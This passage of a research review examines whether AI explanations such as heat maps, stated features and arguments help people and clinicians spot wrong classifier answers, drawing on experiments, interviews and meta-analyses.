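The two best formats worked differently. With the full reasoning, participants accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which would suit an operator for whom wrong labels are especially harmful. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, could easily be due to chance.

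People accepted slightly more wrong answers with the one-sided argument than with no explanation, and they did so with no other format. They also rated this format as helpful more often than any other.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out or could not solve the problem. The next table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

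| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of reasoning | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Argument for | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who said they knew the solution gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and they did about as well with no explanation as with the best one. Explanations seem to have helped more on unfamiliar problems. On problems people thought they might solve, accuracy was 64% with the arguments for and against and 52% with the summary. On problems they could not solve, accuracy was 57% with either format and slightly higher with the full reasoning. Even the best result on these problems, 59%, is closer to guessing than to reliable checking. The groups are small, so the ranking of the formats is uncertain.

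Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they rated the full reasoning as helpful and 36% when they rated it as unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they rated it as helpful (56% versus 67%). Convincing reasoning may have led people to accept wrong answers, or people may have called the reasoning helpful because they already agreed with the answer. Either way, a high helpfulness rating did not mean that the explanation had helped them find mistakes.

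Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted misleading explanations more on hard tasks than on easy ones, so difficulty may make such explanations more dangerous.

### Evidence alongside an explanation

Operators who cannot judge an answer from the AI's explanation may be able to look at the evidence instead. *Show me the evidence* examined this with 208 people who judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, including one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, everyone saw the verdict and a certainty percentage, and could click to read the two documents the AI had used.

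One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict. A second group saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted. A third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty figure. Participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination | Opened every document |
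|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 | 55% |

Neither explanation had a significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but both seem to have reduced how much people read. People without a written explanation were much more likely to open all the documents, so some of the others evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for reading them. They did not make more mistakes, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant passages and most people still read at least some of the evidence. Several participants said they found errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

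Overall, participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. The preference for evidence was stronger in pilot sessions, when participants had unlimited time and had to decide whether the claim itself was true. Some concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers set a five-minute limit and asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict.

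Convenience probably also mattered. The documents opened on the same screen, and only three participants never looked at one. In earlier research that *Show me the evidence* cites, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. The difference fits the cost-benefit model, although the tasks also differed in other ways. For the analyst with a dusty frame, comparable evidence might be footage from a few seconds earlier or from a second camera, ready to play beside the label, whereas a heat map can only highlight parts of the same frame.

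The experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had access to it. Participants could also easily avoid accepting a doubtful verdict by choosing to do more research, whereas many operators have to choose a label at once. Participants did not always judge the evidence well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

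## Clinicians in diagnosis experiments and interviews

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers, and many didn't know enough to judge whether an explanation was good. Clinicians have years of training in the task, so they should be better at spotting a bad explanation. Several research groups have shown clinicians a classifier's explanations alongside images from real patients, but nearly always in online surveys that didn't affect any patient's treatment.

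### Dermatologists and a classifier that names its reasons

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built explanations that dermatologists could compare with what they saw. Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look like an ordinary mole. In 3,611 magnified photographs of melanomas and moles, fourteen dermatologists who knew each diagnosis marked the features that supported it, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The researchers trained a network to find these features and had it report a melanoma if it found at least two that indicate one. The stated features therefore determined the diagnosis, unlike the reasons many other systems give. Doctors saw the diagnosis, the features in words, an outline around each feature on the photograph, and the classifier's confidence.

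In the main experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed photographs alone, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles counting equally, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with both. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%. These figures overstate the effects because they average the percentage change on each image. A rating that rises from 2 to 4 counts as a 100% increase, but one that falls from 4 to 2 counts as only a 50% decrease. On the ten-point scale, average trust rose from about 6.7 to just under 7, or roughly 3.5%, and clinicians' confidence rose by a similar amount. The explanations may not account for the whole rise,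 because every clinician saw them last and alongside a new confidence figure.

Dermatologists agreed with the classifier slightly more often with explanations (79.5%) than without (77.1%). When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this could be due to chance. If the classifier was right on about 81% of these photographs, as it was on the researchers' test set, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about two points. Discrimination, the gap between agreement with correct and incorrect diagnoses, would then have fallen from about 17 points to 14. This rough estimate does not suggest that explanations helped dermatologists find the classifier's mistakes.

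Clinicians also trusted the classifier about as much when its confidence was low as when it was high. Without explanations, their trust averaged 6.74 on high-confidence cases and 6.67 on low-confidence ones. With explanations and the confidence figure on the screen, the averages were 6.95 and 6.96. Explanations therefore raised trust about as much on low-confidence cases as on high-confidence ones. Seeing that the classifier's confidence was low made clinicians slightly less confident in their own diagnoses but did not reduce their trust in the classifier.

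Trust depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis (7.55 when they did, 4.8 when they did not) than on whether they shared the classifier's reasons for it. In the first phase, clinicians had chosen features from the same list that the classifier used, so the researchers could measure how much their reasons overlapped. Among cases where both reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanomas and slightly negative for moles, perhaps because the classifier often described a mole as a "melanoma simulator", a reason many participants did not accept. The analysis left out cases where the clinician and the classifier disagreed, in which a good reason might have changed the clinician's mind.

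Clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). The group that lost the most accuracy rarely examined such images. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people need some knowledge to verify a reason. But according to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

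The dermatology group later found a larger effect on accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a camera tracked their eyes. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the classifier's diagnosis alone. Their eyes stopped more often on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the classifier, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

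### Neurosurgeons and heat maps

A heat map gives a doctor less to check than a named feature does, because it shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier's answer but not which features in those parts mattered. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps with 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada. Each participant read up to 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive kind of glioma) or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first on their own, then after seeing the classifier's answer, and then after seeing a heat map. The classifier was right on 88% of the scans.

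The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% with the classifier's answer and 88.5% with the heat map. The second increase was not significant. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often their answers matched the classifier's.

| | Alone | With the classifier's answer | With the heat map too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the classifier was right (670 decisions) | 86% | 91% | 92% |
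| Same answer when the classifier was wrong (89 decisions) | 44% | 53% | 52% |

Discrimination stayed close to 40 points throughout. The classifier's answer led neurosurgeons to change 44 decisions, 36 of them for the better. The heat map led them to change 13 more, nine for the better and four for the worse. They had already committed to a decision twice before seeing the heat map, so the experiment may understate the effect of showing a heat map together with the label.

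Jin and colleagues had compared 16 ways of making heat maps and chosen the one that best reflected how the classifier reached its answers. They therefore attributed the lack of benefit to the maps naming no clinical features and giving no explicit reasons, which left doctors no better able to recognise a wrong answer. A map's quality could also mislead doctors. Neurosurgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely each map matched their own judgment. One map for a correct answer averaged 3.1, while one for an incorrect answer averaged 6.7, although the researchers doubted the official diagnosis in the second case.

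The neurosurgeons' trust in the classifier rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw statistics on its accuracy, and averaged 6.6 after 25 cases with its answers and heat maps. As in the experiments with photographs and digits, knowing the classifier's accuracy had a clearer effect on trust than seeing explanations of its answers.

### When explanations clash with clinicians' own reasoning

Doctors usually see a heat map after or alongside the label, so their opinion of the label can affect their opinion of the map. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, reversed the order. Twelve British radiographers qualified to interpret X-rays looked at 18 examinations of bones and joints. They saw the images first, then heat maps, then the classifier's label of normal or abnormal.

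On abnormal examinations, the radiographers disagreed with the heat maps 46% of the time and fully agreed with the marked location only 22% of the time, yet they agreed with 26 of 30 verdicts. Their trust was more strongly related to agreement with the heat map (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6) than to agreement with the verdict (0.3 to 0.4). Both relationships are far stronger than the 0.087 in the melanoma experiment, but the methods differed. Rainey and colleagues asked people for their opinion of a heat map and then about their trust, so one answer probably influenced the other. Chanda and colleagues calculated the overlap from features that clinicians had chosen earlier, and only for cases on which clinician and classifier agreed.

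The radiographers said they would hardly ever change their decisions, so the experiment shows more about trust than about reliance.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine British sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. This is hard even for trained people. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a growth chart. Nobody trains to estimate it by eye, so the researchers say there are no experts at this task.

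Participants estimated the ages from 65 images, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation marked parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data. The average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with the explanation added. Again, the explanation's effect was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its answer every time. When they had explanations, they ignored a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

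Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 out of 5 without explanations to 3.0 with them, and average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant. Individual participants responded very differently to the explanations. One participant's estimates fell within the model's suggested range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. Another went from 97% to 69%, and said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

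Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants' trust fell because the model's reasoning did not match their own. One participant said the model used an area of the skull where interference made it impossible to see anything with the naked eye, but added that the algorithm might be able to detect something there. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how well explanations matched participants' reasoning.

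Participants who said the explanations helped them tended to become more accurate, whereas in several earlier experiments such ratings predicted improvement poorly. The researchers tested many possible predictors on only ten people, so this result needs to be replicated. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

A model may find real information where people can't see any, and an operator who demands familiar reasons will then reject some of its best answers. Building a classifier to use only features that doctors recognise avoids this conflict, but Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that it may stop the classifier from finding patterns that doctors miss.

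### When the classifier is wrong

Doctors may still make mistakes when a classifier gives reasons that are familiar to them. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists at a German hospital to judge how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the classifier's rating. For another 12, they also saw its scores for features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its edge was. For the remaining 12, they also saw typical images illustrating the scores. The classifier was wrong about half of the nodules in each set.

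When the classifier was right, the radiologists' accuracy rose with the amount of explanation they had. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with both scores and images than with the rating alone, while scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong ratings also tended to rise with more explanation. Even so, five of the six said the scores had helped them judge malignancy.

Each set had only six wrong ratings and used different nodules, so the sets may have differed in difficulty. The radiologists also saw a single flat slice of each scan instead of the full three-dimensional scan they would normally view. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this made them less confident and easier to persuade. An operator looking at a blurred image is in a similar position, with less information than usual.

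*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations on the X-rays.

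Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat-map explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, but the difference between those two figures was not significant. Heat maps should be most likely to expose an error when a model has a systematic fault, yet they seem to have prevented at most a small part of the harm.

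### Ambiguous and difficult cases

Few of these experiments compared easy cases with hard ones, but some used inherently difficult cases. Radiologists put a breast image in category 4 of the standard BI-RADS scale when it looks suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, although many such findings turn out to be benign. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that a heat map alone did not make radiologists more accurate on these cases, but a heat map together with the algorithm's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%. The algorithm's certainty was also the main influence on whether radiologists changed a diagnosis. The radiologists found the heat maps unintuitive at first because the maps mostly marked the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue.

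*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian and Bayrak, 2025) tested a breast cancer system with 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores raised their trust but led to overreliance, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the system, and participants took longer to decide. Slowing down on doubtful cases seems sensible. A high score helps only if the classifier is usually right when it gives one.

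Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, compared a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text as ways for a conversational AI to present its reasons. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients whose lung lesions could be tumours or similar-looking infections. Trust was highest with highlighted text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Although the researchers had chosen a difficult kind of diagnosis, the doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, which left few mistakes for any explanation to prevent. Everyone saw an explanation in some form, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped.

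*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) reports that clinicians in Bangladesh were most willing to trust a system's explanations for a pregnant patient at medium risk. The authors suggest that the explanations work well for ambiguous cases. However, the figures imply that nine of 14 clinicians would trust them for that patient, compared with an average of seven for the other two patients, and a difference of two clinicians is too small to establish a pattern.

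### What clinicians ask for

When asked, most clinicians say they want explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* describes a survey in which 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. When Gallée and colleagues asked their six radiologists what makes AI trustworthy, four mentioned explanations, though five mentioned performance.

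Clinicians are more selective about viewing explanations when they decide case by case. Before each heat map appeared, Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three of the 35 said yes on fewer than 30% of scans, five never did, and three always did. They were more likely to want a heat map when the classifier disagreed with them. At the end, they chose their reasons for looking at heat maps from a list of 15. The most common were to build and calibrate their trust (18 people), to verify the classifier's decisions (16) and to resolve doubts about a prediction (15). Ten chose uncertainty about a difficult case.

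Doctors who look at explanations mainly when they disagree with the classifier save time, but they miss cases where both make the same mistake. The neurosurgeons' own first answers matched 39 of the classifier's 89 wrong answers. An ambiguous scan could easily mislead both, and nothing would then prompt the doctor to look further.

In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care about software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). Six of the 14 said explanations matter more when the patient's condition or the decision is complex. Some thought junior staff would need them most. Participants also expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with the software and saw whether its warnings were right.

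The researchers then showed them two explanations of the same warning, each produced by a different method. In one example, the main factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second explanation left it out. The conflict did not trouble most participants. They would examine the patient anyway, and one senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Another doctor preferred the explanation that "fits with my ground truth". Three participants worried that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

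The interviews could not test the limits of this tolerance, because every warning in the examples was correct. Participants said that repeated false alarms would destroy their trust. Intensive care staff can also check the patient, so they can use a warning without deciding which explanation is right. The analyst with the dusty frame cannot make a similar check. If two heat maps mark different parts of the frame, the analyst learns that at least one is an unreliable guide to the classifier's reasons, but not whether the label is wrong.

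When a case is ambiguous, some clinicians want to see the model's uncertainty and pass the decision to colleagues. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic while the psychologists tried out a screening tool on invented patients. The tool predicted which of four treatments a patient needed, for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. For each treatment, a shape on the screen showed its probability and how much that probability varied over 100 runs of the network. The screen also listed the questionnaire scores and personal details that counted for and against the prediction.

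The psychologists confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" but understood the shapes. One said that if the shapes overlapped too much, "it would need to be reviewed by the team". Another said they would spend longer on an uncertain case. They were willing to let the tool send clear cases straight to an interview, but one objected strongly to letting it turn patients away. All five wanted it to take account of what patients had written in their own words, which could change the meaning of a score or reveal a risk of suicide.

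One invented patient had low scores on every questionnaire, so several psychologists didn't know what to recommend. The tool predicted a specific phobia, and the explanation showed that the patient had answered yes to a question about having one. The psychologists had overlooked this answer. By pointing them to it, the explanation made the prediction easier to check, much as the drawn route did in the maze experiments.

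The first patient's case was less reassuring. The symptoms fitted both depression and social phobia, and one undecided psychologist adopted the tool's prediction early on. A colleague said trust had grown "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Agreement is weak evidence that the tool is right when the case is ambiguous and the clinician and the tool are using the same questionnaires.

Clinicians do not always ask for the explanations developers expect. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built software to look for signs of cerebral palsy in infants' movements. The developers had assumed they would need heat maps or similar methods, and one was surprised that "the clinicians didn't demand detailed explanations". The team decided that a graph of the software's predictions in five-second steps served clinicians better. After re-watching one infant's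 recording, a clinician carried out a standard movement assessment, and the clinicians decided to monitor the child more closely.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV-care staff at a South Carolina clinic for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*. The staff tried a mock-up that displayed three patients' risk of treatment failure, and they wanted explanations that would help them act. They used familiar clinical measurements to make sense of the predictions, but said that patients' social circumstances were central to their own judgment of risk. An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its prediction and still omit what the clinician considers most important.

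In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists said they would have fairly high or high trust in AI assessments. One added that this applied to easy cases, and that trust should be fairly low when the breast tissue was harder to assess. The dermatologists' ratings suggest that doctors may not lower their trust in this way when looking at a particular image, although the two studies measured difficulty differently.

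### Stated needs and measured gains

The classifier's diagnosis raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for the dermatologists and 5.2 for the neurosurgeons. Explanations added less than one further point for each group. Even in the eye-tracking experiment, the gain was a modest 2.8 points. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) likewise links heat maps more often to better opinions among clinicians than to better decisions.

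Clinicians may value explanations so highly because they misjudge how explanations affect them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues with AI-assisted X-ray reading, in which the type of explanation changed how much doctors relied on the AI, largely without their noticing. Nagendran and colleagues, whom Nicolson and colleagues cite, found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much those explanations influenced their prescriptions. Interviews are therefore poor evidence that explanations improve decisions. The Australian and American interviews also used prototypes, and the Danish ones used invented patients, so participants were partly predicting how they would behave.

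The experiments mostly score one diagnosis at a time, which would barely capture some of the uses that clinicians describe. The German radiologists said that feature scores reminded them of the criteria for malignancy and that example images could draw their attention back to something they had missed. Seven of the neurosurgeons wanted to learn from the classifier. Intensive care staff wanted explanations to suggest what to investigate next, which could help a patient even if the original warning was no more accurate.

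Clinicians may also use an explanation to persuade colleagues. A junior doctor in the Australian study said such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than a colleague's intuition. That could help a junior doctor who has noticed a real problem, but a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction could persuade colleagues just as easily.

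Clinicians might also use explanations to justify a decision to a patient, which a diagnostic accuracy score would not measure. So far there is little evidence that they want explanations for this purpose. The 15 reasons that Jin and colleagues offered the neurosurgeons did not include talking to patients. Among the closest options, one person chose legal requirements, one chose preparing for a discussion with colleagues, and nobody chose writing a report or patient chart. However, the neurosurgeons were reading anonymous scans in a survey and had no patient to whom they had to justify a decision.

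## Reviews and meta-analyses

Explanations added less than one percentage point to the accuracy of the dermatologists and the neurosurgeons. A single experiment may not detect a small effect, or may show one by chance, so researchers have combined many experiments in meta-analyses. These show that people are slightly more accurate, on average, when they see an explanation with the AI's answer than when they see the answer alone. None of the meta-analyses separates easy inputs from hard ones.

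### Pooled effects on accuracy

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues published the earliest synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). They searched in February 2022 and found 393 articles, but only nine met their criteria and reported the necessary figures. Haag later extended the work to 14 papers in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024) and to 27 in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026).

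To combine results from different tasks, these analyses divide each difference in accuracy by the standard deviation, which measures how much participants' scores varied. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare explanations with the AI's answer alone, the standard deviation was roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. An effect of 0.1 in the table therefore means about half a percentage point to one percentage point of accuracy. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

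| | Papers | AI with explanations, against no help | AI with explanations, against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

In the 2026 analysis, the comparison with no help includes about 4,589 people, and the comparison with AI alone includes 7,706. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's answer. The extra effect of explanations barely changed as the number of papers tripled, but the narrower interval in 2026 made it statistically significant. The three analyses share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent analyses would be.

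Results varied a good deal between experiments. I², which estimates the share of that variation beyond what chance would produce, was 86% in 2026 for the comparison with no help and 50% for the comparison with AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect of explanations in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could do noticeable harm in one setting and noticeable good in another.

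All three analyses excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because people may carry what they learn in one condition into the next. This precaution is reasonable, but it rules out the design used in the neurosurgeon study and many other studies of clinicians.

Only two of the nine articles in the first synthesis used images, and one of those tested a confidence figure, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as an explanation. In the other, people judged whether photographed meals exceeded a certain fat content. They were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the AI's answer alone. The meal study was the only one of the nine in which Schemmer and colleagues found some form of appropriate reliance. In several of the others, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

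### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag (2026) rated each of the 33 experiments in the analysis for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they assigned participants to groups, or that they excluded participants afterwards. Seventeen experiments had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

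Compared with AI alone, the effect of explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer significant. The steady rise may be partly due to chance, since the 2024 analysis found 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38 for the same groups, but the high-risk experiments had the largest effect in both analyses. The low-risk figure of 0.05 is probably the best estimate of the average benefit, which amounts to roughly a quarter to half a percentage point.

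The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). In 2026 the effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, including heat maps, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The intervals for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) include both a useful benefit and a real harm. The ranking is also not stable, since the effect for counterfactuals was 0.17 in 2024. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but the data seem too limited to show more than that no type is clearly better.

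There is also reason to expect that no type of explanation is clearly best, because a single category can include displays with different effects. "Examples" is one such category. Displays that show only cases from the predicted class made wrong labels more convincing in some experiments, while displays that reveal the classifier's past mistakes helped people catch new ones. Haag suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task, which is close to Fok and Weld's view.

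### How an average can hide a reversal

A small gain on many easy inputs can hide a loss on a few hard ones when results are averaged, as with the operator in the opening section. If the two cancel out, the experiment shows no overall effect, and pooling many such experiments would only estimate that average more precisely.

I² does not show whether the benefit differed between easy and hard inputs, because it measures differences between experiments, and each experiment has already averaged over its own inputs. When Haag removed five outlying results from the 2026 comparison with AI alone, I² fell from 50% to 15% while the effect hardly changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. This suggests that most experiments found a similar small average benefit.

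The average also depends on the mix of inputs researchers choose. In Nguyen and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, reweighting the photographs moved showing examples from among the worst options to the best.

Accuracy can also hide a change in reliance. If a classifier is right three times in four, and people accept 2 percentage points more of its right labels and 6 points more of its wrong ones, their overall accuracy stays the same. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis. People followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them, and much of the increase came from wrong predictions, yet overall accuracy hardly changed.

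The averages exclude some hard inputs. One of the nine articles in the first synthesis had tested people on cases unlike the AI's training data, but Schemmer and colleagues used only the familiar cases to keep the experiments comparable. Haag suggested in 2024 that future work examine task complexity, but the 2026 analysis did not test it.

These analyses also do not measure trust calibration, as Haag acknowledges. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a separate meta-analysis, pooled 90 studies of trust, most of which used questionnaires. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, so explainability accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied considerably between studies (I² = 78%). A positive correlation is desirable only if the systems deserved more trust, and the pooled figure cannot show whether they did.

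### Many ways to score reliance

Researchers measure reliance in different ways, which would be another obstacle to a meta-analysis. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure appropriate reliance. The table shows the most common behavioural measures.

| Measure | Papers | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | How often the final decision is right |
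| Overreliance | 13 | Following wrong advice |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | How often people who start out wrong switch to right advice |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | How often people who start out right resist wrong advice |
| Underreliance | 8 | Rejecting right advice |
| Agreement | 8 | How often the final decision matches the AI's |
| Switching | 8 | How often people who disagree at first adopt the AI's answer |
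| Accuracy after disagreement | 5 | How often the final decision is right when the person and the AI disagreed at first |

Even measures with the same name can differ. For example, suppose an operator judges 100 images alone and then sees the classifier's labels, 40 of which are wrong. The operator had already made the same mistake on 20 of those 40, and keeps the wrong answers. The operator was right at first on the other 20, but switches to the classifier's wrong label on five of them. Of the 60 images with correct labels, the operator initially disagreed with the classifier on 30.

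Overreliance is 25 out of 40, or 63%, if it includes every wrong label the operator accepted. It is 5 out of 20, or 25%, if it includes only the right answers the operator gave up. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those 5 by all 50 initial disagreements, which gives 10%.

The choice matters most on hard inputs, where an operator and a classifier are more likely to make the same mistake, because the two lower figures don't account for shared mistakes. Measures that start from the operator's own answer are also less informative when the image is unreadable. The first answer is then largely a guess, so researchers can learn little about the operator's judgment when the operator abandons it.

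Most of the 22 papers separated right advice from wrong. Eight reported both overreliance and underreliance, and nine reported both of the "relative" measures, with one paper in both groups. Task difficulty is covered less well, and Raees and Papangelis write that researchers often do not consider it when they measure appropriate reliance. Their summary of what affects reliance cites only two of the 22 papers on task difficulty, one of which is the paper on the maze studies. The digit and review experiments by Cau and colleagues are also among the 22, so at least three of the papers address difficulty.

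Most of the evidence also comes from people with little stake in the task. Twenty of the 22 papers tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

### The quality of medical imaging studies

Studies of clinicians avoid the problem of relying on novices, but many are small. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and the median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies (16%) at low risk of bias and about 60% at high risk. These ratings partly reflect size, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

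The review counts how many studies found a positive effect but does not pool effect sizes. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the classifier got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications. Both studies that found a benefit tested designs meant to discourage people from accepting wrong answers.

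Twenty-three of 34 studies reported better decisions, but that count overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes the neurosurgeon study, in which the heat map added no significant gain.

The low-risk studies are less encouraging than the totals. In the only one that tested a system live, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and did not affect trust. Another study found that 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood an explanation. Surveys in the low-risk group were more positive, but they collected clinicians' opinions and did not test whether explanations improved diagnoses.

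### What a future meta-analysis would need

To find out whether explanations help on hard inputs, researchers would have to report how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones, separately for easy and hard inputs. An experiment comparing a group that sees explanations with one that does not would have eight acceptance rates. From these, a meta-analyst could calculate how well people told right labels from wrong ones at each level of difficulty, and whether explanations made them better or worse at it. Researchers would also have to report the number of decisions behind each rate and the number of different images, which was a weak point of the digit experiment by Cau and colleagues.

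Researchers would also need to measure difficulty before the experiment, separately for people and for the classifier. If they called an input hard because participants got it wrong, the explanation could affect which inputs counted as hard. To assess trust calibration, they would need both trust ratings and the classifier's accuracy at each level of difficulty.

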